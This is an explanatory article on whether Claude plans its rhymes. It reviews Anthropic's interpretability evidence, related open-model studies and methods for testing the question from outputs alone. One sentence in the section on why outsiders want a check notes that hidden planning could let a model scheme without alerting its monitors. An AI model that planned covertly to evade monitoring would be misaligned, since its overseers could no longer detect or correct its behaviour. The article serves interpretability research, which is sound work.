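# Testing from outside whether Claude plans its rhymes

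## The claim about Claude's rhymes and the terms needed to test it

In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku often plans its rhymes. The main example was a rhyming couplet, two consecutive lines whose last words rhyme. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that internal representations of possible end words, including "rabbit" and "habit", were active before the model had written any of the second line. They concluded that the model used these representations in composing the line. The team had set out to show that Claude does not plan ahead, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

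### How a language model writes a line

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, fragments of words, and special characters such as line breaks. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

A sampling rule then picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the computation runs again. If the rule always takes the most likely token, as Anthropic's did for the carrot couplet, the same prompt should give the same line every time. The lines vary if the rule instead draws at random according to the probabilities. The model never outputs a draft of the whole line in this loop, so if it has a plan for "rabbit" while producing "His", that plan exists only in the computation that produces that token.

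That computation consists of activations, long lists of numbers that the model calculates between the incoming tokens and the outgoing probabilities. Each layer, or stage of processing, produces one list for each token position. Claude is a transformer, the standard design for language models. In a transformer, some components process information within a position, while the attention layers move it from earlier positions to later ones. If $h_{\ell,i}$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$ and position $i$, then $h_{\ell,i}$ depends on the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_i$ but not on any later tokens. The computation at later positions can use $h_{\ell,i}$ but can't change it.

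This is why the line break after "grab it" is an interesting place to look. The model finishes computing the newline token's activations before it generates "His", the first word of the second line. Any information in them about "rabbit" must therefore have been computed from the request for a couplet and the first line.

The same fact limits what a plan at the newline could be. Suppose random sampling gives "rabbit" on one run and "habit" on the next. The prompt was identical, so the newline activations were identical too. They could have made both words more likely than, say, "carrot", but they couldn't have determined which of the two Claude wrote.

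The activations over "grab it" also stay readable throughout the second line. A model can go back to them when it needs a rhyme, so good rhyming alone is not evidence of planning.

Researchers who can see a model's activations look in them for features, which are directions or units that respond to a recognisable concept such as the word "rabbit". They can also steer the model by adding or suppressing such a direction while it writes. Only Anthropic can do this with Claude, because Claude is a closed model. The company does not release the weights (the learned numbers that define the model), and outsiders reach the model through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns text. Outsiders control the prompt, and where the API allows it they can also supply the first words of Claude's reply, a technique called prefill. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen are open models,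 so anyone with suitable hardware can download their weights and read or overwrite any activation.

### Planning and improvisation

The rhyme word is the last word of a couplet's second line, here "rabbit". A rhyme family is all the words that rhyme with one another, such as "light", "night" and "bright".

Forward planning means that the model internally represents a line's ending before writing the line, and that this representation causes the ending. In the carrot couplet, the activations would have to represent "rabbit" before "His" appears, and that representation would have to cause the line to end in "rabbit".

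Backward planning means using that representation to choose earlier words that lead naturally to the ending. The word "like" may have been chosen this way, since it lets the line compare a man's hunger to an animal. A comparison would lead less naturally to "habit". When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the "rabbit" representation, the model dropped the comparison and called the hunger "a powerful habit".

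The alternative to planning is improvisation, which the team expected to find. An improvising model writes "His hunger was like a starving" by choosing each word to make sense after the one before, without regard to how the line will end. It then needs a noun for a hungry creature with some interest in carrots, and the noun must sound like "grab it", so it chooses "rabbit". An improvising model can therefore write exactly the same couplet as a planning model.

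Because a model can produce the same output with or without planning, definitions of planning have to specify what causes the output. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the strictest definition in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. For an input of $n$ tokens, they count a model as planning only if it has a representation of some token or concept $t$ that meets two conditions. The representation must cause the model to output $t$ later than the next token, at a position $n+k$ with $k > 1$. It must also cause the model to output a context in which $t$ fits.

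They insist on causes because a model's future words can be predictable from its activations even when it isn't planning. The next number from a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is predictable, but nobody would say that the model plans. Their example for the second condition is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the word "is" would have come next whatever the capital was. The representation causes the ending but doesn't affect the words leading up to it, so this is forward planning without backward planning.

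Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, use the same two terms a little more loosely. For them, a planning representation need only encode some property of the later word, which in their poetry experiments is mostly the rhyme family. This difference changes which models count as planners. They describe implicit planning as universal in the open models they tested, starting from one billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model's weights). Nainani and Watts (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, require the model to select a particular future token in advance and write towards it. They conclude that Gemma-2-2B, an open model with two billion parameters, improvises on the poem task where Claude 3.5 Haiku plans. The methods also differ, so the definitions are probably not the whole explanation, but whether a model plans can't be settled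 without specifying what the plan has to contain.

### Four claims in one

The statement that Claude plans its rhymes bundles together four claims, any of which could fail while others hold:

1. The sound claim: before the second line begins, the model holds the sound that the line must end on.
2. The word claim: at that point the model also holds a specific word with that sound, such as "rabbit".
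3. The shaping claim: that word influences the middle of the line, for instance the choice of "like".
4. The newline claim: all this happens at the newline token.

The sound claim requires the least of the model, because the first line is already in the text and its last word fixes the sound. The task is still not trivial, since "grab it" is two words and "rabbit" is one, the spellings differ, and the model has only ever processed text. How the model connects the two is partly unexplained. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025), a study of sound in the open model Llama 3.2, points out that Anthropic's researchers did not rigorously examine the phonetic representations that their rhyme circuits depend on.

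A model can also have the rhyme sound available without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the eventual rhyme word from the activations at a single position. The probes did well at the newline in the largest open models of the three families they studied. Yet in all but one of the models they tested, replacing the newline's activations with those from a poem with a different rhyme had almost no effect on the ending. One explanation they offer is that the newline's activations pick up information about the preceding word that later computation doesn't use.

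The word claim goes further because it is about particular words within the rhyme family. Pushing a model from "-ing" endings to "-ight" endings shows control over the sound, but it doesn't show whether the model ever represented "light" as opposed to "night". In Anthropic's example, "rabbit" and "habit" were both active, so for Claude the claim is that it has a shortlist of words and has not yet committed to one. A model can also plan a word without the rhyming sound, since the researchers could make Claude end lines on "green" where "green" did not rhyme.

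The shaping claim is about backward planning. Of the claims in the bundle, it is the most likely to leave evidence in the wording, and it can be false when the others are true. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models often identify a rhyme ahead of time when they complete couplets, but that even the large ones seldom plan far ahead. Such a model can identify its rhyme early without using it to shape the line until near the end.

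The newline claim is only about where the plan is located. The planning site is the token position whose internal state carries the planned rhyme and causally affects the ending. Anthropic placed it at the newline. Maar and colleagues could redirect the rhyme in all the open models they tested by steering at the last word of the first line, but in only a few by steering at the newline. If Claude's plan were at "it" in "grab it", the newline claim would be wrong, but Claude would still be planning.

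Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, splits this last claim into three parts. Anthropic's steering experiment implies that the intervention works at only one position, that this position is the newline, and that features for the planned word are active there. The single position is weak evidence by itself, because steering a model towards "green" just before it emits the last word will tend to change that word even if the model is improvising. The result is evidence of planning because the effective position was several tokens before the word that changed, and the planned word was represented there.

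### Why outsiders want a check

Hanna and Ameisen note that hidden planning, which never appears in the output, could let a model scheme without alerting its monitors. Ma and Rui add that ordinary tests of behaviour may underestimate how much of this planning models do. So far the evidence about Claude comes from Anthropic, and a claim like this about a widely used model should rest on evidence from more than one team.

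The claim also rests on few examples. Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as existence proofs, evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, and they call their selection a biased sample shaped by the limits of their tools. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they leave open whether the tool missed such features in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan. Their evidence therefore supports something closer to "Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans its rhymes" than the broader claim that "Claude plans its rhymes".

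The other obstacle is the tool Anthropic used, a cross-layer transcoder, which is an auxiliary network that imitates part of the model's internal computation in units that people can interpret. Training one requires the model's own activations and, according to Maar and colleagues, days on a high-end processor for even a modest open model. They conclude that outsiders cannot independently reproduce the Claude findings, and Jacopin writes that nobody outside Anthropic has checked the steering result end to end. Anthropic released its tracing method in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), but the release works on open-weights models, and Claude is not one.

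Anthropic has since repeated the analysis itself, using the same carrot couplet. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a different tool, which translates activations into written descriptions and back again. The descriptions at the newline pointed to "rabbit", and steering with an edited description changed the rhyme about half the time. The second model and method strengthen the evidence. But Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), warns that the descriptions can be wrong. Anthropic had also already published the couplet with its ending, so the newer model may have seen both lines in training, and the "rabbit" at the newline could be partly a memory of the poem.

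Open models differ so much from one another that we can infer little about Claude from whether one of them plans or improvises its rhymes. Gemma-3-27B, the exception in Ma and Rui's experiments, relies on its newline activations, while a Llama model more than twice its size does not. To find out what Claude does, anyone outside Anthropic has to test Claude itself, and through the API that means a text-only test, which uses only prompts and outputs.

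## What Anthropic observed inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

A text-only test of Claude's rhyme planning checks predictions that come from the circuit Anthropic reported for the carrot couplet. The team inferred "rabbit" from the model's activations in several steps, each of which adds some uncertainty, because the activations don't contain it as a readable word.

### A more readable copy of the model

Claude's MLP layers, which consist of neurons, process information within each token position. A single neuron usually has many unrelated functions, perhaps because the model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons. A researcher would therefore learn very little from watching individual neurons while Claude writes about a rabbit.

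Lindsey and colleagues instead trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to imitate the MLP layers. "Cross-layer" means a feature can contribute to the output of later layers as well as its own. Only a few features are active at any one time, and many respond to a single recognisable concept. The researchers labelled a feature by reading passages in which it was active and looking for what the passages had in common.

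Replacing Claude's MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model that only approximates Claude. So for each prompt, the team added error nodes, which correct for the difference between the two. They also copied Claude's attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, and held them fixed. The corrected model matches Claude on that one prompt, but nobody can interpret the error nodes, and they may contain part of the mechanism.

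With the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is easy to calculate:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of the source feature $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the target feature $t$ on this prompt. An attribution graph maps these effects. The researchers start from an output such as "rabbit" and trace back through the contributing features to the prompt. They prune the features and connections that contributed little, then group the remaining features by hand.

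For example, Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas promoted features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". Because the graph describes the replacement model, this was only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the team suppressed the Dallas features in Claude itself. The Texas features became less active, while those for naming a capital hardly changed. When the team replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento".

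To suppress a feature, the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its original value, which pushes the model away from the concept instead of only switching the feature off. Injections can be strong too. In a case study about synonyms, the team had to inject features at six times their natural activity to change the output. The interventions therefore show how a feature can affect the output, but its effect in an ordinary run may be smaller.

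The procedure is also partly circular, because it fixes activations up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some internal effects will agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important check. They also labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of changing them, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results.

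### The circuit behind "rabbit"

The team started at the last word of the carrot couplet and traced its causes backwards. Anthropic expected an improvising model to have two parallel paths, one for the rhyme and one for the meaning, that met only at the end of the line.

The graph looked different, because important parts of the circuit were at the newline, before the second line began. The main path ran as follows:

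1. Features active on "it", the last word of the first line, activated features for rhyming with "eet/it/et".
2. The rhyme features activated features for candidate words, including "rabbit" and "habit", at the newline.
3. At the last position before the rhyme word, the candidate features promoted features for saying "rabbit".
4. Those features raised the probability of "rabbit" as the next token.

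A good rhyme for "grab it" has to match more than the final "it", which even "rocket" nearly matches. The full circuit also contained features for earlier sounds in the candidate words, such as the "ab" they share with "grab". "Rabbit" and "habit" match both sounds.

In the graph, the features that represent "rabbit" at the newline are separate from the features for saying it. The newline features don't make Claude write "rabbit" there, since the next token is "His". They affect the rhyme several tokens later, when the features for saying "rabbit" become active. Attention has to carry the information from the newline to the end of the line. Because the researchers copied the attention patterns from Claude's own run, the graph can show that the information got there, but not why the model attended to the newline. Lindsey and colleagues found the same weakness in a case study about antonyms,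 where their method missed a crucial interaction because it worked by changing the attention pattern.

### Changing the plan at the newline

The researchers then suppressed the features at the newline for the planned words and rhyme sounds, injected different ones, and measured the probability of the final word. These changes strongly affected the final word. The researchers did not resample the line in these experiments, so the newline must have influenced the ending directly as well as through any effect on the words in between.

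When Anthropic's researchers subtracted "rabbit" and let Claude rewrite the line, the line ended in "habit", which the graph had already shown as the other candidate. This is good evidence that Claude had a shortlist of possible rhymes.

For the "green" experiment, Anthropic took a feature from a different poem, where it had represented a planned word. The feature is active on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings. When Anthropic injected it at the newline, Claude wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed with "grab it". The injection therefore overrode whatever else in the model favours a rhyming word at the end of the line.

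The team also tested token positions one at a time, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green", and found an effect only at the newline. If the "green" feature just made "green" a more likely next word, injecting it right before the end of the line should have worked best. It had no effect there, which suggests that the feature stores a word for later use. The result is also hard to dismiss as the researchers forcing a word into the output.

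The same experiment is much less informative about the first line. It used features that are active only at the newline, so it could have missed a plan that Claude stored in some other form at "it", the last word of the first line. The interventions on rhyme sounds were also at the newline. The last word therefore remains a possible planning site in Claude, and it is the position where Maar and colleagues could redirect the rhyme in every open model they tested.

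### Effects on the rest of the line

Lindsey and colleagues made a second attribution graph to find out whether the planned word affects the middle of the line as well as its end. This graph traced the causes of the word "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The same "rabbit" features appeared in it, and they promoted a group of comparison features, which are typically active just before phrases such as "like a".

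The graph is therefore consistent with the change to "a powerful habit" when the team suppressed "rabbit". That change is the most direct evidence for backward planning in the carrot couplet, because it affected a word before the rhyme.

The researchers then repeated their earlier interventions and let Claude write the whole second line from the start, with 500 samples per experiment. The structure of the line changed to suit the new ending. With that many samples, the standard error of an estimated probability is at most about two percentage points, so sampling error is a minor concern. But the samples all come from one couplet, so drawing more wouldn't show whether other couplets work the same way.

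In a broader test on 25 randomly chosen poems, the team injected "rabbit" or "green", and Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If each poem was tested once with each word, that is 35 successes in 50 trials. This is a large effect, because poems about other subjects would almost never end a line with either word by chance.

Lindsey and colleagues print four of the successful cases. These are the ends of the lines:

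| First line | Second line, no injection | With "green" | With "rabbit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "its gentle light" | "the peaceful night" | "the meadow's verdant green" | "a lone white rabbit" |
| "the raindrops fall" | "enchanting us all" | "wet and green" | "like a timid hare" |
| "a reader's delight" | "a bibliophile's might" | "vibrant and green" | "hop and bounce like a rabbit" |
| "a bot named Claude" | "were never flawed" | "helpful and green" | "chat like a rabbit" |

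The "rabbit" column fits the circuit for "like" well, since three of the four lines introduce the rabbit with a comparison. In the poem about books, Claude seems to have prepared for the ending, because the pages "hop and bounce" before the rabbit appears.

The "green" column is weaker evidence of backward planning. In three of the lines, "and" joins "green" to an earlier adjective. A model could write "who tried to be helpful" without planning for "green", then add "and green" at the end. These lines show that the injected word controls the ending, but they give little evidence about whether it shaped the words before it.

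One of the "rabbit" successes ends in "hare". The count may have included near-synonyms, or the example may not belong in the table. The "rabbit" feature may also represent the animal more than the word. Claude would then have partly a meaning in mind at the newline, and could still change the exact word while writing the line. Four hand-picked examples can't show which explanation is right, but they are a reason not to assume that a planned-word feature fixes the exact word.

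### How often Claude plans

These findings don't show how common planning is. The team found planned-word features in only about half of their poems, and they say their attribution graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts of all kinds that they have tried.

Claude ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases across the 25 poems, while the researchers found plans in only half of the poems they examined. If the two sets of poems are comparable, Claude can probably use a word injected at the newline even in some poems where the researchers found no plan. This makes it more plausible that the transcoder missed some plans, but it doesn't prove it, because a model may be able to follow an injected plan in a poem where it wouldn't have made one itself.

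There are so few examples partly because the analysis is slow. Anthropic estimates that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort. Even then, the method captures a fraction of the model's computation, and some of the mechanisms it reveals may be artefacts of the tools. The interventions make this less likely for the carrot couplet, since they changed the output of Claude itself, but they don't show that the graph is complete. Claude could also use other mechanisms to find a rhyme, including improvisation, alongside planning.

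### Evidence from newer Claude models

Anthropic's researchers have since looked for planned rhymes in newer models with tools that don't depend on a transcoder. These include the written descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations and the Jacobian lens, a method that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study mainly of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

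The lens finds a direction in the activations for every token in the model's vocabulary. It starts from an average of derivatives for each layer $\ell$:

$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}_{i \le j} \; \frac{\partial h_{L,j}}{\partial h_{\ell,i}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's final layer. The derivative measures how a small change to the activations at position $i$ affects that layer at the same or a later position $j$. The researchers average it over such pairs of positions in a thousand prompts and then apply the model's output weights. For each token, this gives the direction that on average makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Including later positions makes the lens suitable for finding plans.

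Their example begins with the line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model went on to write "Prepared to face the coming fight". The researchers then exchanged "fight" for "light" in the model's activations. If $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the lens directions for the two words and $V = [v_s \; v_t]$, the operation is

$$c = V^\dagger h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

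where $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The vector $c$ contains the amounts of "fight" and "light" in the activations $h$, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. Everything outside those two directions stays the same. After the swap, the model wrote "morning light" in place of "coming fight".

I find this a cleaner test of the word claim than the "green" injection.

"Fight" and "light" both rhyme with "night", so the swap changed the word but not the rhyme. It also changed the preceding word from "coming" to "morning", even though "coming light" would have been grammatical. Holding only the sound "-ight" until the last moment would not explain that earlier change.

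The swap is less informative about where the plan is and how early it affects the line. The researchers applied it at every token position, so the effect could have come from the newline, from the position just before "coming", or from several places together. The word that changed also comes right before the rhyme. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model chose "Prepared to face" with "fight" in mind.

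Gurnee and colleagues also compared methods for finding the planned word at the newline in a set of poetry prompts. The Jacobian lens recovered it substantially better than the logit lens, an older method that applies the model's output weights directly to intermediate activations. A third method, the tuned lens, recovered almost nothing. It is trained to match the model's next-token prediction, and the token after a newline gives little information about a rhyme at the end of the line. One would expect this pattern if the activations at the newline contain a word for later use.

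Another experiment removed Sonnet 4.5's ten most active lens directions at each position, except those for words it was about to write. The model then wrote much worse sonnets than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But the same treatment also damaged translation and summarisation, so the result doesn't isolate rhyme planning.

This study also uses the carrot couplet to test an automated investigator. The investigator, a copy of Opus 4.6, had to assess four claims about how Opus 4.6 planned the couplet. It did about as well with the Jacobian lens as with the written descriptions of activations. But the correct answers came from the earlier study that used those descriptions, so the result shows only that the two tools agree, and both could be wrong. Another problem, also present in the earlier study, is that Opus 4.6 may have seen the published couplet in training.

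The study describes only the one rhyme swap in detail. Its success rates for swaps, such as 70% on Sonnet 4.5, come from factual questions with an unstated intermediate step. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the lens finds something significant inside models, but cautions that it is easy to read too much into post-hoc analysis of such results. That objection applies less to the soldier couplet than to the study's broader claims about a "global workspace", because the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku had already predicted a planned rhyme.

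## What the text alone can and cannot reveal about a plan

An outsider can see only the couplets Claude writes. However many it writes from the same first line, they can't show whether Claude chose the rhyme word before or after the words leading up to it, because both orders can produce the same lines with the same frequencies.

### Two orders of writing with the same output

Let $x$ be the first line, $r$ the rhyme word, and $y$ the opening of the second line, meaning everything before the rhyme word. The probability of a particular second line can be written in two ways:

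$$P(y, r \mid x) = P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r) = P(y \mid x)\,P(r \mid x, y)$$

The product $P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r)$ describes a writer who picks the ending and then composes an opening that leads to it. The product $P(y \mid x)\,P(r \mid x, y)$ describes one who composes the opening and then picks an ending to fit. The two products are equal for every distribution of couplets, so for any writer who picks the ending first, there could be another who picks it last and produces exactly the same text.

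Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose that after the carrot line a writer ends on "rabbit" with probability 0.6 and on "habit" with probability 0.4. The opening contains "like" in 80% of the "rabbit" lines and 10% of the "habit" lines. Multiplying gives the share of each kind of line:

| | Opening with "like" | Opening without "like" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in "rabbit" | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
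| Ends in "habit" | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1.00 |

A planner would choose a row first, while an improviser would choose a column first. The improviser would write "like" 52% of the time, perhaps because comparisons are a common way to describe hunger, and 0.48/0.52 = 92% of those lines would then end in "rabbit", because the comparison needs an animal. Across thousands of these couplets, "like" would strongly predict "rabbit" whichever word the writer chose first, so the association is not evidence of planning.

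Claude always outputs the opening before the ending. What is in dispute is how it calculates the probability of "like" when it gets there. A model with a shortlist of rhymes could weigh them up:

$$P(\text{like} \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(\text{like} \mid x, r) = 0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.52$$

A model without a shortlist could arrive at 0.52 from general patterns in English verse, so the sampling rule would receive the same number with or without a shortlist.

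Lindsey and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the plan without changing the first line. An outsider can't do that, because the API only lets them change the text that Claude reads.

### What a change of rhyme can refute

The argument about the two orders applies to one first line at a time. Comparing different first lines is more informative, because the opening words of an improviser's second line shouldn't depend on the rhyme it has to end with.

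To state this precisely, split the first line into its meaning $m$ and the rhyme sound $s$ that it imposes on the next line. For an improviser,

$$P(y \mid m, s) = P(y \mid m)$$

for every sound $s$. Suppose a reworded carrot line keeps the meaning but ends on a different sound, and "like" now turns up in 20% of the openings instead of 52%. If the meaning really is the same, and there are enough samples to rule out chance, this improviser can't be the author.

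The earlier such a difference appears in the line, the more it reveals about timing. If even the first word of the second line depends on the rhyme sound, the model must have used information about that sound before writing any of the line.

In practice, nobody can hold the meaning completely fixed. "Snatch it" means nearly the same as "grab it", but a language model responds to the words themselves, and it may associate "snatch" with thieves and "grab" with snacks. A difference between two openings could come from these associations rather than from rhyme. One pair of first lines is therefore very weak evidence, and a convincing test needs many pairs in which the wording varies in unrelated ways.

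Ruling out the improviser also doesn't show that Claude plans. Many of the poets in Claude's training data presumably had a rhyme in mind before they finished the line. A model trained to predict their words will learn which second-line openings tend to follow which first lines, and it could reproduce those openings without representing an ending. Its text would still depend on the rhyme as a planner's does, because the poets it imitates were planning.

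The result is also ambiguous if the openings don't change with the rhyme. Claude may be improvising, it may have planned different words that happen to suit the same opening, or it may hold the rhyme from the start and use it only for the last word.

The regeneration test looks for the same dependence in reverse. Maar and colleagues remove the first line and the rhyme word, then check whether the model still supplies a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance. A model that improvises its rhymes should do no better than chance, unless the topic suggests the rhyme. For example, a line about bedtime will tend to end in "night" whether or not an earlier line rhymed with it.

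### Measuring how the ending narrows

A researcher can also follow how predictable the ending becomes as the line grows. After the first $t$ words of the second line, $w_1, \dots, w_t$, the ending distribution gives the probability of each possible rhyme word:

$$p_t(r) = P(r \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_t)$$

Its entropy measures how uncertain the ending still is, in bits:

$$H_t = -\sum_r p_t(r)\log_2 p_t(r)$$

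Entropy is zero when only one ending is possible and one bit when two are equally likely. In the invented example, it starts at 0.97 bits. It drops to 0.39 bits if the writer uses "like" and to 0.81 otherwise.

Low entropy at the start of the line doesn't show that a model has a plan, because it may just have few options. "Grab it" has very few good rhymes, so the ending will be fairly predictable even if the model improvises. High entropy isn't evidence against a plan either, since a model may be planning around several candidate words. Entropy also falls on average as the line gets longer, whether or not the writer plans, although an unexpected word can raise it. The entropy curve is most useful for comparing conditions, such as the same opening after two different first lines.

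The result also depends on whether the researcher counts words or rhyme families. If Claude always rhymes correctly, the rhyme family is certain from the beginning, so its entropy is zero throughout, which shows only that Claude can rhyme.

A researcher can estimate the ending distribution without access to the model's weights. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) cut a model's response off after each token, let the model continue from there many times, and counted the final answers. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on seven tasks and found forking tokens, single tokens that sharply change how the text continues. On one trivia question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, after which nearly all the probability moved to a wrong one, Mia Sara. For a couplet, the researcher would cut the second line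 after "His hunger was", collect the continuations and count the rhyme words.

In couplets, a fork at an unexpected token is weak evidence against planning. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that such forks might mean that a model decides the outcome as it writes instead of planning it. "His hunger was like" leads naturally to "a starving rabbit", and "His hunger was a" leads to "powerful habit", so the fork falls at the choice between "like" and "a", two words that look unimportant. Yet in Anthropic's attribution graph, the planned word "rabbit" helped promote "like". If a model has two candidate rhymes and samples its words at random, some token has to make one of them more likely, and that token will look like a fork.

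Their full method weights the continuations by token probabilities, which some APIs return. An outsider can do without these by sampling whole continuations from the truncated line. If $c_r$ of $S$ continuations end in the word $r$, the estimate and its standard error are

$$\hat p_t(r) = \frac{c_r}{S}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_t(r)\,(1-p_t(r))}{S}}$$

The sampling temperature, which controls how much likely tokens dominate, should be 1 so that the model draws tokens at its own probabilities.

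The error shrinks only with the square root of $S$, and small samples can show convincing forks where none exist. Suppose one word raises the chance of "rabbit" from 60% to 70%. With 20 continuations before the word and 20 after, the standard error of the difference is about 15 percentage points, so the change would be indistinguishable from noise. With 200 on each side, it is just under 5 points, and the change would be barely detectable.

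In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) checked this on two open eight-billion-parameter models answering multiple-choice questions. The noise shrank almost exactly as the formula predicts. Most of the jumps seen with 20 continuations per token disappeared with 1,000, but a few real forks remained.

They also developed a way to use fewer samples by locating the forks and pooling the counts between them. At 30 continuations per position, it worked about as well as taking three times as many samples. But it gave no advantage at the largest forks, and a line of verse has few positions to pool. For couplets it makes more sense to take the extra samples, since each continuation is only a few words long.

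Small samples underestimate entropy because rare endings often don't turn up. With 20 continuations and ten reasonably likely rhyme words, the estimate is about a third of a bit too low. The error is smaller late in the line, when fewer endings remain possible, so a small study will tend to understate how much the range of endings narrows.

### Between a full plan and none

A model could also do something in between, such as planning only the rhyme sound and choosing the word when it gets there. The start of the line could still depend on the rhyme, because some constructions make it easier to end on a given sound.

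It is hard to tell from text alone whether Claude plans a particular word or only a rhyme sound. An outsider can change the required sound by rewriting the first line, but the first line doesn't determine which word Claude will choose within the rhyme family. Asking Claude to end on "rabbit" would show whether it can write towards a given word, but not whether it chooses a word to write towards when nobody names one.

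A model might also write much of the second line with little planning, then retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line as the end approaches. Hanna and Ameisen describe a circuit in Qwen-3 that does this. Such a model's second lines should begin the same way whatever the rhyme, and differ only near the end. A text-only test can look for the word where they start to differ.

But that word shows when the rhyme starts to affect the output, which may be later than when it becomes available to the model. In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but significantly affect the next word only at certain points, usually late in the line. A reader of this model's couplet could conclude that it attended to the first line's ending only late in the second line, even though the rhyme information was available throughout.

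### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

There is also disagreement about why a model would carry information about future words at all, given that pretraining scores it on the next token. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations:

- *Pre-caching*: the model computes and stores features that are irrelevant to its current prediction because they are likely to be useful later.
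- *Breadcrumbs*: the features that are most useful for the current prediction are also the ones that help later, so the model leaves a useful trace without preparing for the future.

"Rabbit" at the newline would be pre-cached if the model computed it only for later use and it didn't help predict "His". It would be a breadcrumb if representing hungry animals already helped the model choose how to begin the line.

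The difference comes from training. Let $\ell_j$ be the prediction error at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ the model's weights as used at position $i$. Training adjusts the weights along the gradient

$$\sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

The terms with $j > i$ encourage pre-caching because they reward the computation at one position for reducing errors at later ones. Wu and colleagues removed these terms, a method they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but it never learns to make them useful for later positions. The myopia gap, the difference in performance between a myopic model and an ordinary one, measures how much pre-caching helps.

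The first experiment used an artificial task that was very hard to do without pre-caching. At each step the model received a number $x_n$, and at random steps it had to output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. A small transformer can't easily compute ten sines at once, so it does better to compute each one when the number arrives and store it. The ordinary models did this, while the myopic ones performed little better than a model that always outputs zero. Ordinary training produced pre-caching even when the model had to output the sum at only one step in a hundred, so that it never needed about 90% of the values it stored.

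The results for ordinary language were very different. The researchers trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with both ordinary and myopic training. Its prediction error (cross-entropy, where lower is better) was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier positions scored 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier positions, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation.

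Pre-caching became more important with size in Pythia, a family of open models tested up to 2.8 billion parameters, so the GPT-2 result is a poor guide to Claude. The figures are also averages over ordinary text, where couplets are rare, so they would hardly change even if a model pre-cached every rhyme it wrote.

A follow-up, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026), adds a third explanation, circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature learned because it is useful in one place will also appear in places where it isn't. Features for "rabbit" might appear at the newline partly because the model needs them just before it writes the word.

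Rofin and colleagues also tested the pre-caching explanation on Gemma-2-2B. They switched off individual features and compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on predicting the next token. They then checked which features a simple linear map relied on to read off tokens up to five places further ahead. The map relied less on the features with mostly delayed effects. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs and conclude that look-ahead comes from similarity between the features needed at different positions, not from implicit planning.

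It is good evidence about why future tokens are often readable from activations in general text, but weaker evidence about rhymes, since Anthropic's "rabbit" features caused the ending and were not just readable. The same study found that features related to code and other formal structure were more likely to have extreme ratios of delayed to immediate effects. Rhyme is also a formal constraint, so it may not behave like average prose.

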